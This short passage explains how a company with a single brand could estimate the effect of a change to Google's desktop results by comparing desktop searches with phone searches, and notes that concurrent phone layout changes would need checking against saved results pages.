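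A company with only one brand has no second group for comparison, but it could compare desktop searches for its name with phone searches, because phones have no right-hand column. Google may have changed the phone layout in the same weeks, so the company would need saved copies of phone results pages to check whether the comparison is fair.
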